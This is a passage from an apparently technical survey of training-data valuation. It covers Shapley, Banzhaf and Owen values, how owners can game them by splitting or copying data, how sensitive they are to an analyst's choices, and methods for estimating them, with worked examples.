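When documents are complementary, an owner can instead raise their total score by splitting one. Suppose documents A and B are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) points out that A's owner can gain by cutting A into two halves that are useless without each other. Each of the three necessary documents then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the owner's total rises to 2/3. Under the Banzhaf value, each of the three scores 1/4, and the owner's total stays at 1/2.

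With k pieces, the Shapley total is k/(k + 1) and the Banzhaf total is k/2^k, the same as for copies in the author question. Under leave-one-out, however, copying reduces the owner's total to zero, while splitting raises it from 1 to k.

In the running example, splitting B into two halves that are both necessary raises its Shapley total from 2/3 to 5/6. Its Banzhaf total stays at 3/4, as the merging property requires.

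Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can give every submitted unit its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to split. The same conflict arises for any rule that pays out the full amount and treats equally necessary units alike, because such a rule must pay 1/3 to each of the three documents.

A registration fee would limit the damage. If A and B share $1,200 equally, a second account would earn A's owner an extra $200, a third another $100 and a fourth another $60. A fee of $80 per extra account would therefore stop the owner at three accounts.

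Burnat and Davidson mainly propose scoring clusters of related units instead of the units as submitted. They link units that seem to be the same, using evidence such as file hashes or similar embeddings (a model's numerical representations of texts or images). They then evaluate v on a standardized version of each cluster, for instance with exact duplicates collapsed into one. On synthetic classification tasks, providers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with clustering.

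This works for copies because they resemble one another. Two halves of a document may have nothing in common, so detecting a split requires other evidence, such as linked accounts or proof of ownership. If that evidence wrongly links two independent documents, their authors must share one score. Burnat and Davidson also tested only payments. If the developer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the duplicates still influence it.

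### Examples, documents or sources

Even when nobody cheats, the scores depend on the size of the units. Most data valuation research treats each data point as a player, but some work, including *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), scores whole datasets.

Suppose one publisher owns A1 and B, and another owns A2. Scoring publishers instead of documents raises the first publisher's Shapley total from 5/6 to 1 and reduces the second's from 1/6 to 0.

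The natural unit is usually whatever the decision concerns. An author who wants to withdraw one article needs a score for that article, and a developer deciding whether to renew a license needs one for the publisher. Someone who wants to pay publishers and also compare their articles needs consistent scores for both.

The *Owen value* provides these. As Rozemberczki and colleagues explain, it is computed like the Shapley value, but only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. When a unit is scored, every other group is therefore either entirely present or entirely absent, while the members of the unit's own group join one at a time, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes. The scores within a group add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single unit.

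If A1 and A2 form a group, four of the six orders remain, those in which B comes first or last. B gets the credit in the two orders where it comes last, and A1 and A2 each get it in one of the other two.

| Groups | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A1 with A2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A1 with B | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Grouping A1 with A2 gives half the credit to each required fact. It also removes the incentives to copy and to split, since adding or dividing documents within a group does not change the group's total. But this protection depends on how accurate the list of groups is, because an owner who registers two companies can still split documents between them.

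*Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) applies the Owen value to training examples collected by several organizations, averaging over orders of the organizations and over orders of the examples within each one. Real data often has more levels, such as sentences within documents within websites. The Winter value, from game theory, extends the Owen value to nested groups, but Rozemberczki and colleagues reported in 2022 that machine-learning researchers had not yet adopted it.

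### Small changes to the outcome

A developer who has chosen the units still has to specify v completely, including its value for subsets on which nobody would ever train a model. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) examine three choices that are easy to defend either way.

An analyst must choose how to handle very small subsets. A linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The analyst could add a penalty that makes the solution unique, or could treat so little data as worthless and assign it the value of an untrained model. Diehl and Wilson found that a widely used software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

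In the running example, an extreme version of this choice is to treat any model trained on fewer than three documents as untrained. The behavior then appears only when all three documents are present, so each document's Shapley value becomes 1/3, even though the model trained on all the data hasn't changed.

Another choice is the scale of the outcome. Mean squared error and its square root always agree about which of two models is better, but they can disagree about which training document is. Suppose models trained on some subsets of documents C, D and E have these errors:

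| Trained on | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| C | 64 | 8 |
| D | 81 | 9 |
| C and E | 16 | 4 |
| D and E | 4 | 2 |

With three units, C's lead over D under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value is half the sum of its leads in these two comparisons. With squared error, the lead is (17 − 12)/2 = 2.5, so C ranks higher. With the square root, it is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so D ranks higher.

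The third choice is how to weigh different mistakes. For a yes-or-no classifier, Diehl and Wilson subtract a multiple of the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, and vary that multiple between 1 and 1.5.

The study tested each choice separately on three classification and two regression tasks, using logistic and ridge regression. For every training example, it compared the most and least favorable scores that a choice allowed. In the credit dataset, varying the cutoff for small subsets between zero and a tenth of the data could change the median example's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some examples' payments by up to 15 times the average. These are differences between extremes, so two analysts who chose independently would usually disagree by less. Still, differences of that size make the payments hard to defend.

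The Banzhaf value gives very small subsets almost no weight. Its rankings were much more stable than the Shapley rankings when the cutoff changed, but about as unstable when the other two choices changed. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets entirely. Changing the scale with an increasing transformation cannot affect its ranking, because each score subtracts a different v(N without i) from the same v(N), and the transformation keeps the v(N without i) values in the same order.

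### Choosing the outcome to favor someone

An analyst who wants to favor certain contributors can try several defensible outcomes and report the most convenient one. Diehl and Wilson show that this takes little extra computation. An analyst who has stored the average outcomes for each subset size can calculate the scores for every cutoff without training another model. Linearity makes it even easier to try different weights for mistakes, because the analyst can score true positives and false positives once each and then combine the two sets of scores for any weight.

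Outsiders would find this hard to detect because each outcome is reasonable by itself. But an honest analyst can use the same shortcuts to report how much each score depends on the choice of outcome. Diehl and Wilson cite a chest X-ray study by Tang and colleagues (2021) as exemplary. Tang and colleagues repeated their valuation with other models and test sets.

### A geometric measure of robustness

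Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, developed a way to measure this dependence for a family of outcomes. They first compared rankings on eight classification datasets, using 100 training examples from each. They used the same models and random orders for every outcome, so only the outcome could change the ranking. The table gives Kendall correlations for five of the datasets. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

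| Dataset | Shapley, accuracy and F1 | Banzhaf, accuracy and F1 | Shapley, accuracy and log loss | Banzhaf, accuracy and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| cpu | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that switching from accuracy to F1 reverses the order of almost three quarters of all pairs. The Banzhaf value was the more stable rule under that switch on seven of the eight datasets, but the less stable one on five of the eight when the switch was from accuracy to log loss (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better).

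The geometric method relies on linearity. If every outcome of interest is a weighted sum α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ of two basic measures, an example's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for u₁ and u₂. Tamine and colleagues plot each example as a point with these two scores as coordinates. Each outcome corresponds to a direction (α₁, α₂), and the examples are ranked by the order of their points along that direction. As the direction rotates, two examples swap places when it becomes perpendicular to the line through their points.

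For yes-or-no classifiers, the two measures are the share of test cases the model correctly labels positive and the share it labels positive, correctly or not. Accuracy equals twice the first share minus the second, plus a constant, so its direction is (2, −1). F1 is a ratio, which Tamine and colleagues approximate with a linear function whose direction is (1, 0). The angle between the two directions is about 27 degrees.

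The robustness measure R_p is the average angle through which one can rotate from a random starting direction before p pairs of examples have swapped order, divided by 45 degrees. The average angle can't exceed 45 degrees, which it reaches when all the points lie on one line through the origin. With 100 examples there are 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower the Kendall correlation from 1 to about 0.8. On the credit data, R_500 was 0.08 for the Shapley value and 0.82 for the Banzhaf value, whose points lay almost on a line. Calculating R_p requires no further training once the scores for both measures are available.

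R_p averages over every direction, including outcomes that nobody would choose, such as labeling as many cases positive as possible, so it can disagree with a comparison of two specific outcomes. On the pol data, the Banzhaf value has the better R_500 (0.19, against 0.09 for the Shapley value), although the Shapley ranking changed less between accuracy and F1. For classifiers, the method also excludes log loss, the outcome for which the Banzhaf value did worst. Someone with only two or three candidate outcomes would learn more by directly comparing the rankings those outcomes produce.

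Changing the learning algorithm also changes the scores. Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the outcome and replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. On four datasets, the average rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

### When a coarse ranking is enough

Defenders of these scores can reply that many uses do not need exact numbers. Someone cleaning a dataset only wants the worst examples to rank near the bottom, and it does not matter whether a mislabeled image is third from last or thirtieth. Diehl and Wilson's results partly support this. When they discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of examples, the choice of outcome affected whether an example was kept or discarded for only 2% to 5% of the data, though that is still a fifth to a half of the number discarded.

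Tamine and colleagues also measured how many of the top examples two rankings share, but some of these overlap figures are hard to reconcile with their correlations. On the breast data, they report that the Shapley rankings for accuracy and F1 share only 45% of their top 50 examples. That would require more than 700 reversed pairs, but a Kendall correlation of 0.95 allows only about 124. The correlations alone limit the defense, because a coarse ranking survives the switch from accuracy to F1 under either rule on the breast data, but only under the Banzhaf value on the credit data.

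An analyst who needs only a coarse ranking can compute it for several defensible outcomes and discard only the examples that rank near the bottom in all of them. This approach doesn't work for setting payments, because every contributor has to receive a definite amount.

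## Computing the scores

Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for n units takes 2^n training runs, one for each subset, while leave-one-out takes only n + 1. Practical methods therefore either train on a sample of the subsets or replace retraining with a method that needs less compute.

### Sampling orders

*Permutation sampling* estimates the Shapley value by averaging each unit's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them. In the running example, A1's estimate is the fraction of sampled orders that begin with B and then A1. The exact value is 1/6, and an estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.037.

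Jia and colleagues state how many orders are enough when v lies between 0 and 1. They measure the total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the scores. To keep it below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to sample

(2n/ε²) · ln(2n/δ) orders

Each order takes n training runs, so the number of runs grows as n² log n. For 1,000 units, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2.1 million orders, or 2.1 billion runs. The method takes less computation if the model can be updated with each new example instead of retrained from scratch. One pass through an order then gives every unit's credit, so the number of complete trainings grows as n log n.

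This guarantee can still be nearly useless for ranking. If 1,000 units all have a Shapley value of 0.001, a list of zeros has a total error of only 0.03. Jia and colleagues show that equal scores are a fairly good approximation whenever the learning algorithm is *uniformly stable*, meaning that no single example can change its predictions much. Equal scores require no computation, but they cannot rank the examples. Two units can be ranked reliably only if the error in each score is less than half the gap between their Shapley values.

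### Stopping early

Adding one example to a nearly complete dataset usually changes accuracy by less than the uncertainty due to the finite test set. Ghorbani and Zou's *truncated Monte Carlo Shapley* (TMC-Shapley) therefore stops retraining in each order once v is within a set tolerance of v(N), and gives the remaining units in that order a credit of zero. They set the tolerance by resampling the test set and measuring how much the model's performance varies.

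In the running example, evaluation of the order A1, B, A2 can stop after B because the model already answers correctly. Truncation reduces the average number of runs per order from three to 2⅓ and introduces no error.

Ghorbani and Zou compared TMC-Shapley with exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, using logistic regression, and found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995. On datasets of 100 and 1,000 examples, they tried a cruder rule that evaluated only the first quarter of each order. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

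Truncation fails when v reaches its final value and then moves away from it. Suppose document C teaches a model a harmful behavior and document D suppresses it, so the behavior appears only if the model trains on C without D. The Shapley values are 1/2 for C and −1/2 for D. But v is 0 both with no data and with all the data, so TMC-Shapley stops before adding either document and scores both as zero.

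### Group testing

Permutation sampling uses each training run for at most two units, the one just added and the one added next. Jia and colleagues designed an alternative that uses each run for many comparisons, and named it after *group testing*, in which a laboratory pools samples from many people and tests the pool.

The method estimates differences between scores. For each run, it chooses a subset size k from 1 to n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), and trains on a random subset of that size. To compare units i and j, it adds up v(S) over the runs that include i but not j, subtracts v(S) over those that include j but not i, and divides by the total number of runs. It then multiplies the result by

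Z = 2·(1 + 1/2 + ··· + 1/(n − 1))

Finally, it looks for scores that have approximately these differences and add up to the whole result.

In the running example, Z is 3, and the six subsets of one or two documents are equally likely. The subset of A2 and B is the only successful one that contains B but not A1, so the expected difference between the scores of B and A1 is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. The expected difference between A1 and A2 is zero because each succeeds in one subset without the other. The three scores must add up to 1, so A1 and A2 each get 1/6 and B gets 2/3.

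The bound on the number of runs grows as n(log n)² instead of n² log n. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, reduced the constant in this bound and simplified the method. They add an artificial null unit whose Shapley value is zero by definition, so the difference between any unit's value and the null unit's is that unit's own score.

They also explain why the method is less efficient than it looks. A run helps compare i and j only if it includes exactly one of them, and the share of runs that do is 2/Z, or about 13% with 1,000 units. Several studies found no visible advantage over permutation sampling, and Wang and Jia found none when they tested the improved version.

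One reason is that permutation sampling measures changes in v directly, while group testing adds and subtracts whole outcomes. Suppose v is 0.9 for every subset, including the empty one. Permutation sampling gives every unit a score of exactly zero after one order, but group testing's scores approach zero only as large positive and negative terms cancel over many samples.

### Using every run for every unit

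The Banzhaf value has a simpler estimator. In their paper on that value, Wang and Jia include each unit in a training subset by tossing a coin, train on many such subsets, and estimate unit i's score as

(average v over subsets with i) − (average v over subsets without i)

They call this *maximum sample reuse*, because every run is used in one of the two averages for each unit. In the running example, v averages 1/2 over the four subsets with A1 and 1/4 over the four without it, so A1's score is 1/4. For B, the averages are 3/4 and 0, so its score is 3/4.

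According to their proof,

(32/ε²) · ln(5n/δ) runs

are enough to bring every score within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 units, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 37,000 runs. The standard bound for permutation sampling requires about 2.1 million runs to estimate every Shapley value to the same accuracy. Doubling the number of units would add only about 2,200 runs to the Banzhaf estimate.

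This logarithmic growth holds only for a fixed error in each score, and the scores shrink as the dataset grows. If v lies between 0 and 1, the squares of the Banzhaf values cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 units can have a score of 0.1 or more. Telling the others apart requires a smaller ε, and halving ε quadruples the number of runs in the bound. Wang and Jia prove that every method needs a number of runs at least proportional to 1/ε, because a unit that matters in very few contexts looks irrelevant until a run happens to include one of those contexts.

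The same subtraction does not work for the Shapley value. Take a subset S of s units. For each member, S is the result of joining s − 1 others, so its outcome needs the weight p_(s−1). For each non-member, S is the set that the unit would join, so the same outcome needs the weight p_s. If each unit is included with probability q, the probability of drawing S must equal both

q·p_(s−1) and (1 − q)·p_s

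The ratio p_s/p_(s−1) must therefore be q/(1 − q) at every subset size. With three documents, the Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the ratio is always 1. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the ratio is first 1/2 and then 2.

Wang and Jia call maximum sample reuse a unique advantage of the Banzhaf value, but their proof works for any weights with a constant ratio, including those of the weighted Banzhaf values. If every unit is included with probability t, the average over subsets with a given unit minus the average over subsets without it equals the height of that unit's marginal curve at t.

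One can still use every run to estimate every unit's Shapley value by weighting outcomes according to subset size, but coin-toss sampling makes some weights extreme. With 20 units, the outcome of training without any data would need a weight of about 26,000 and would come up about once in a million runs. Choosing a subset size uniformly at random, and then a random subset of that size, reduces the largest weight to 21.

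### The average marginal effect

Lin and colleagues estimate the *average marginal effect* (AME), the average height of the marginal curve over a chosen distribution of t. With their usual t values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the AME is 0.20 for A1 and A2 and 0.70 for B. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value.

For each run, they draw a value of t, include each unit with probability t, and record v. They then code each unit's presence as a number:

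1/t if the unit is included, −1/(1 − t) if it is not

For a fixed t, the expected product of this number and v is g_i(t), the average outcome with the unit minus the average outcome without it. The codes for different units are uncorrelated, so a linear regression of v on all the codes recovers every AME at once, up to a known scaling factor. Duplicate documents cause no problem for the regression, because the codes record which documents were included, not their contents.

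An ordinary regression would need more runs than units. Lin and colleagues instead use LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. If only k units have a nonzero AME, the number of runs needed grows as k log n. Researchers can use the same trained models to explain any number of behaviors, because the choice of subsets does not depend on which behavior is being explained.

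In one test, they planted 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and trained about 12,500 models. On average, 97% of the images they identified as responsible for a wrong prediction were poisoned, and they found 54% of the poisoned images. In their largest test, they grouped 1.2 million ImageNet images into 5,025 sources by web address. With about 740 models, every source they identified was poisoned, and they found 78% of the poisoned sources. To save time in this test, they started from the model trained on all the data and fine-tuned it on each subset. The drawback is that the starting model has already learned from the images each subset excludes.

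They also saved runs by scoring groups first and then the members of suspicious groups. In a dataset of product reviews by 300,000 users, this approach had found 60% of the poisoned users after 1,500 runs, with almost no false alarms, while the version without groups had found none.

The assumption that few units matter is realistic for planted poison but not for a behavior that many documents support. For example, each of 100 interchangeable copies has a Shapley value of 0.01. With the four usual values of t, each copy's AME is less than one billionth because at least one other copy is almost always present, so LASSO would give all 100 a score of zero.

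Computing Shapley values with this method requires values of t close to 0 and 1, where the codes become very large, so Lin and colleagues cut off both ends of the range. If more data never lowers v, a cutoff of 0.01 at each end can introduce a total error of at most 0.32 in the scores, which is a weak guarantee because the scores add up to at most 1.

### An exact formula for nearest neighbors

For some models, computing the Shapley value requires no sampling. A K-nearest-neighbor classifier labels a test example according to the K training examples closest to it. Let v be the number of those neighbors with the correct label divided by K, or 0 when there is no training data.

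Number the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let m_i be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not. With at least K examples, the Shapley values are

φ_n = m_n/n

φ_i = φ_(i+1) + (m_i − m_(i+1))/K · min(K, i)/i

The second line compares two examples that are consecutive in order of distance. Replacing one with the other changes v only when fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples are present, and the change is then (m_i − m_(i+1))/K. In the Shapley average, the number of nearer examples present is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to i − 1, so the probability that fewer than K are present is min(K, i)/i.

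Take four examples with K = 1, of which only the second-nearest has the wrong label.

| Example, nearest first | Correct label | Calculation | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1/4 + (1 − 1)/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 1/4 + (0 − 1)/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | −1/4 + (1 − 0)/1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1, as efficiency requires. Example 2 has a negative score because it would cause an error if example 1 were missing and example 3 or 4 were present. Leave-one-out misses this because example 1 is always present when example 2 is removed.

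Sorting the training examples by distance takes the most computation, on the order of n log n steps for each test example. By linearity, a training example's score for a whole test set is the average of its scores for the individual test examples. Other researchers have found fast algorithms for classifiers that give nearer neighbors more weight.

These scores are exact for the nearest-neighbor classifier, but a researcher who applies them to a neural network assumes that the network depends on its data in a similar way.

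### Local Shapley

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of locality to other models. For each test example, they choose a *support set* of training examples that the prediction mainly depends on, such as the nearest neighbors or the examples in the same part of a decision tree. They compute Shapley values within this set and give every example outside it a score of zero.

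The error is small if examples outside the support hardly change the marginal contributions of examples inside it. Suppose each outside example u can change the marginal contribution of an inside example i by at most ℓ(u), and several outside examples together can change it by at most the sum of their ℓ(u). Then the error in i's score is at most half the sum of ℓ(u) over all outside examples, because each u comes before i in half of all orders.

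A support chosen from the full dataset can miss redundancy. In the four-example calculation above, a support of the two nearest examples gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Examples 3 and 4 get no credit as substitutes for example 1, and example 2 no longer appears harmful.

Yang and colleagues also save time by reusing trained models, because the supports of different test examples overlap. They compared their method with permutation sampling on all the data, running both until the scores had nearly stopped changing.

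| Model and dataset | Training runs, all data | Training runs, Local Shapley | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, handwritten digits | 1,126 million | 0.9 million | about 2,400-fold |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 2.8 million | 0.2 million | 13-fold |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 81.7 million | 0.4 million | about 400-fold |
| Graph neural network, scientific papers | 28.2 million | 1.7 million | 28-fold |

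The local scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 with the scores computed from all the data, with the closest agreement for the nearest-neighbor model. For that model, enlarging the support from one example to 20 raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.90. The largest test used 10,000 training images and took less than two minutes, but training a nearest-neighbor model involves little more than storing the data. The graph network still needed 1.7 million runs, which would be infeasible for a language model.

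The way the sampling version reuses models also introduces an error that Yang and colleagues overlook. Suppose one test example has the support {a} and the next has {a, b}. The method trains on the subset {a} only when it processes the first test example, and it draws that subset half the time. When it reuses the outcome to score a for the second test example, it multiplies the outcome by 3, so the average weight is 3/2 instead of the correct 1/2. Their claim that the estimator is unbiased therefore holds only if all supports have the same size. Supports do have the same size for nearest neighbors but generally not for the other three models, so the error may partly explain those models' lower correlations.

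### Training a network to predict the scores

Fast-DataShapley (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to predict Shapley values. This network, called the *explainer*, takes a test image and a label and returns one score for each training example.

Its training relies on another characterization of the Shapley value. Among all lists of scores that add up to the whole result, the Shapley values minimize a weighted average of

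[v(S) − v(no data) − sum of the scores in S]²

where the weight of each subset of s units is proportional to 1/[C(n, s)·s·(n − s)], and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. In the running example, all six subsets of one or two documents have the same weight. If A1 and A2 score x each and B scores 1 − 2x, the squared errors add up to 8x² + (1 − 2x)². This is smallest at x = 1/6.

Sun and colleagues repeatedly sample a test image, a label and a training subset, train a model on that subset, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error. The explainer can then score a new test image without retraining. But it works only for the training set it was built for, and its predictions for new images are reliable only if it generalizes well.

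With 100 training images of handwritten digits, training the explainer took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for TMC-Shapley and 9,609 for group testing. The fastest variant took 183 seconds because it stopped each training run early and treated groups of images as single units. In these experiments the groups were the ten image classes, so the variant provided little information about differences between images of the same digit.

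Sun and colleagues judged the explainer's scores by removing highly ranked examples and retraining, not by comparing the scores with exact Shapley values. The comparison with baseline methods favored the explainer because those methods scored examples for their effect on overall accuracy, while the explainer scored them for the particular image under test.

### Cheaper substitute models

A simpler way to save time is to keep the sampling method but use a *proxy model* that is faster to train. Sun and colleagues prove that if the proxy's outcome is within ε of the real one for every subset, each Shapley value changes by at most 2ε. This bound is too loose to be much help for large datasets. With 1,000 training examples, the average score is at most about 0.001, so even a proxy that is always accurate to within 0.01 could produce a completely different ranking.

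Ghorbani and Zou tested a proxy called G-Shapley, which passes through the data once in random order, takes one gradient step per example, and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. Its scores correlated with those of TMC-Shapley at 0.90 to 0.97 for logistic regression on synthetic data, and at 0.70 to 0.88 for small neural networks. On two image datasets with mislabeled examples, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.57.

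Switching to a different kind of model can change the scores much more. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 health centers for each of ten cancer-prediction tasks, using three types of model.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Range over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Random forest and nearest neighbors | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.57 |
| Logistic regression and nearest neighbors | 0.32 | −0.17 to 0.53 |

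The nearest-neighbor formula would thus have been a poor proxy for logistic regression on these tasks. Sampling error in the scores may explain some of the disagreement, but a proxy needs testing against the real model on at least a few subsets.

### Shapley values from a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley (Wang et al., ICLR 2025) needs no retraining. It treats each gradient step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch.

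Let θ be the parameters before the step, η the learning rate, g_i the gradient of example i's loss, and f the loss on a target example. If only the examples in S took part in the step, the parameters would become θ − η·(sum of g_i over S). The payoff of S is the resulting reduction in f. A first-order Taylor approximation of this payoff is

η · sum over S of ∇fᵀ·g_i

The contribution of a set of examples is the sum of their individual contributions, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out all give example i the same score, η·∇fᵀ·g_i. An example scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

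The second-order approximation adds interactions between pairs of examples in the batch. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally, so i's score becomes

η·∇fᵀ·g_i − (η²/2)·g_iᵀ·H·(sum of g_j over the batch)

where H is the Hessian of f. The Banzhaf value gives the same result, since it also assigns half of a pair's joint effect to each member. The two rules first differ at third order. An example's final score is the sum of its scores over all the steps that used it.

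A model with one parameter illustrates the two approximations. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the training loss and f are both (θ − 1)²/2. A step with learning rate 0.25 on two copies of y = 1 reduces f from 0.5 to 0.125, so each copy's Shapley value is 0.1875. The first-order approximation gives each copy a score of 0.25 because it ignores their redundancy. The second-order term subtracts 0.0625, which makes the score exact.

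The first-order method needs only products of gradients. For the linear layers of a neural network, these can be calculated from numbers that ordinary training already produces, without storing a separate gradient for each example. Wang and others report almost no extra running time for their most efficient version. The second-order method also multiplies a vector by the Hessian, which takes roughly one more backward pass per step. Because the methods add little computation, Wang and others could score training data for GPT-2 and Pythia language models, which would be impractical to retrain thousands of times.

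The drawback is that the scores describe one training run and depend on its order. The game at each step starts from the model that earlier steps produced, so it doesn't account for what would have happened without the earlier data. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on the two copies in separate steps, each with learning rate 0.5. The first copy reduces f by 0.375 and the second by 0.094, so these are their scores. If the copies were instead players in a single game covering both steps, each would have a Shapley value of 0.234.

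The same problem arises with complementary documents. Suppose the model can learn each document in the running example in one step, and training uses A1, then B, then A2. The behavior appears when the model learns B, so B gets all the credit and A1 gets none, as in one row of the table of orders. A1's score of 1/6 came from averaging over all six orders. Real training uses many small steps and often repeats data, which spreads the credit more evenly, but the scores still do not predict the effect of retraining without a document. MAGIC also describes a single run, but it follows each example's effect through all the later steps.

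Yang and colleagues tested In-Run Data Shapley on their graph network. It needed only one training run, but its scores agreed less closely with the Shapley values from retraining than the local scores did, and it selected less useful data. The weaker agreement is partly due to a difference in aim, because In-Run scores describe one model, while Shapley values from retraining describe the learning procedure in general.

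### The methods side by side

In the table, k is the number of units that matter. The growth rates are for a fixed permitted error. For permutation sampling and group testing, this is the total error over all scores, while for maximum sample reuse it is the error in each score, which is easier to keep small.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Training runs | Main assumption | Largest scale reported |
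|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Any semivalue | 2^n | None | 14 examples |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley value | Grows as n² log n | v is bounded | 2,000 images |
| TMC-Shapley | Shapley value | Fewer than permutation sampling | Late additions change little | 3,000 examples, or 60,000 in 146 groups |
| Group testing | Shapley value | Grows as n(log n)² | v is bounded | 100 images in the timing test above |
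| Maximum sample reuse | Banzhaf value, weighted or not | Grows as log n | v is bounded | 2,000 images |
| Sparse regression | AME | Grows as k log n | Few units matter | 50,000 images, or 1.2 million in 5,025 groups |
| Nearest-neighbor formula | Shapley value of a nearest-neighbor model | None | Real model behaves similarly | Limited mainly by sorting |
| Local Shapley | Shapley value within a support set | One per distinct subset | Distant data matters little | 10,000 images |
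| Fast-DataShapley | Shapley value for each test example | Many, before the first score | Explainer generalizes | 100 images |
| G-Shapley | Shapley value of a model trained for one pass | One pass per order | One pass resembles full training | 1,000 examples |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Sum of Shapley values over steps | One | Steps are small | GPT-2 and Pythia models |

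## Can one score per example predict the effect of removal?

The usual way to predict the effect of removing several documents is to add up their scores. Whichever rule produced the scores, the prediction then has the form

v̂(S) = c + sum of s_i over the units in S

where s_i is unit i's score and c is a constant. Heidari and colleagues prove that such an *additive predictor* gives unit i the same marginal contribution, s_i, in every context. If v itself were additive, the leave-one-out score, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value would all be equal. Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids the limitation, but then each example has many scores instead of one.

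No fixed scores can reproduce the running example, because the second differences of an additive predictor are always zero and those of v are not. The best possible predictor is still wrong by 1/3 on some subsets. One that achieves this is

−1/3 + a1/3 + a2/3 + 2b/3

No additive predictor can keep every error below 1/3. Its average prediction for {A1, B} and {A2, B} equals its prediction for B, plus half its prediction for {A1, A2}, minus half its prediction for no data. If every error were below 1/3, the average would be above 2/3, but the sum it must equal would be below 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

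### Two value functions with the same scores

In the example from Wang and colleagues' paper on data selection, three contributors hold separate data in one case (v), and two of the three hold identical data in the other (v′).

| Trained on | v | v′ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

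Every unit has a Shapley value of 1/3 under both functions. But removing unit 1 lowers v by 1/3 and leaves v′ unchanged, and removing units 1 and 3 lowers v by 2/3 and v′ by 1/3.

The Banzhaf values are also all 1/3. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two functions, but it cannot distinguish some others. In the running example, its scores for A1, A2 and B are 0, 0 and 1, the same as if B alone were enough for a correct answer. Removing A1 and A2 together eliminates the behavior in the running example, but would change nothing if B alone were enough.

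The two functions in the table differ only when exactly one of units 1 and 2 is present, and then by 1/3. In any order, this difference adds 1/3 to the contribution of whichever of the two units arrives first and subtracts 1/3 from the other's. Each arrives first in half of the orders, so the effect on their Shapley values cancels. Adding any multiple of this difference to a value function would change its outcomes but not its Shapley values.

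### No better than guessing

Wang and colleagues generalize the example to a theorem. Suppose someone sees only the Shapley values and wants to know which of two subsets, S₁ or S₂, has the higher v. They may use any method, including a randomized one. The method has a lowest probability of being right over all value functions for which S₁ is at least as good, and another over all those for which S₂ is better. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

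S₁ and S₂ could be the training examples that remain after removing two different groups. So without further assumptions about v, we cannot use Shapley values to determine which removal would do more harm.

The theorem excludes the empty set and the full dataset, and it applies only when there are at least three units. With two units, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between the values of each unit alone.

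Wang and colleagues extend the result to every semivalue whose scores stay the same when someone adds a null unit, including the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. They overlook an exception for leave-one-out. If each subset lacks just one unit, the scores do determine the order, because

v(N without i) − v(N without j) = (j's score) − (i's score)

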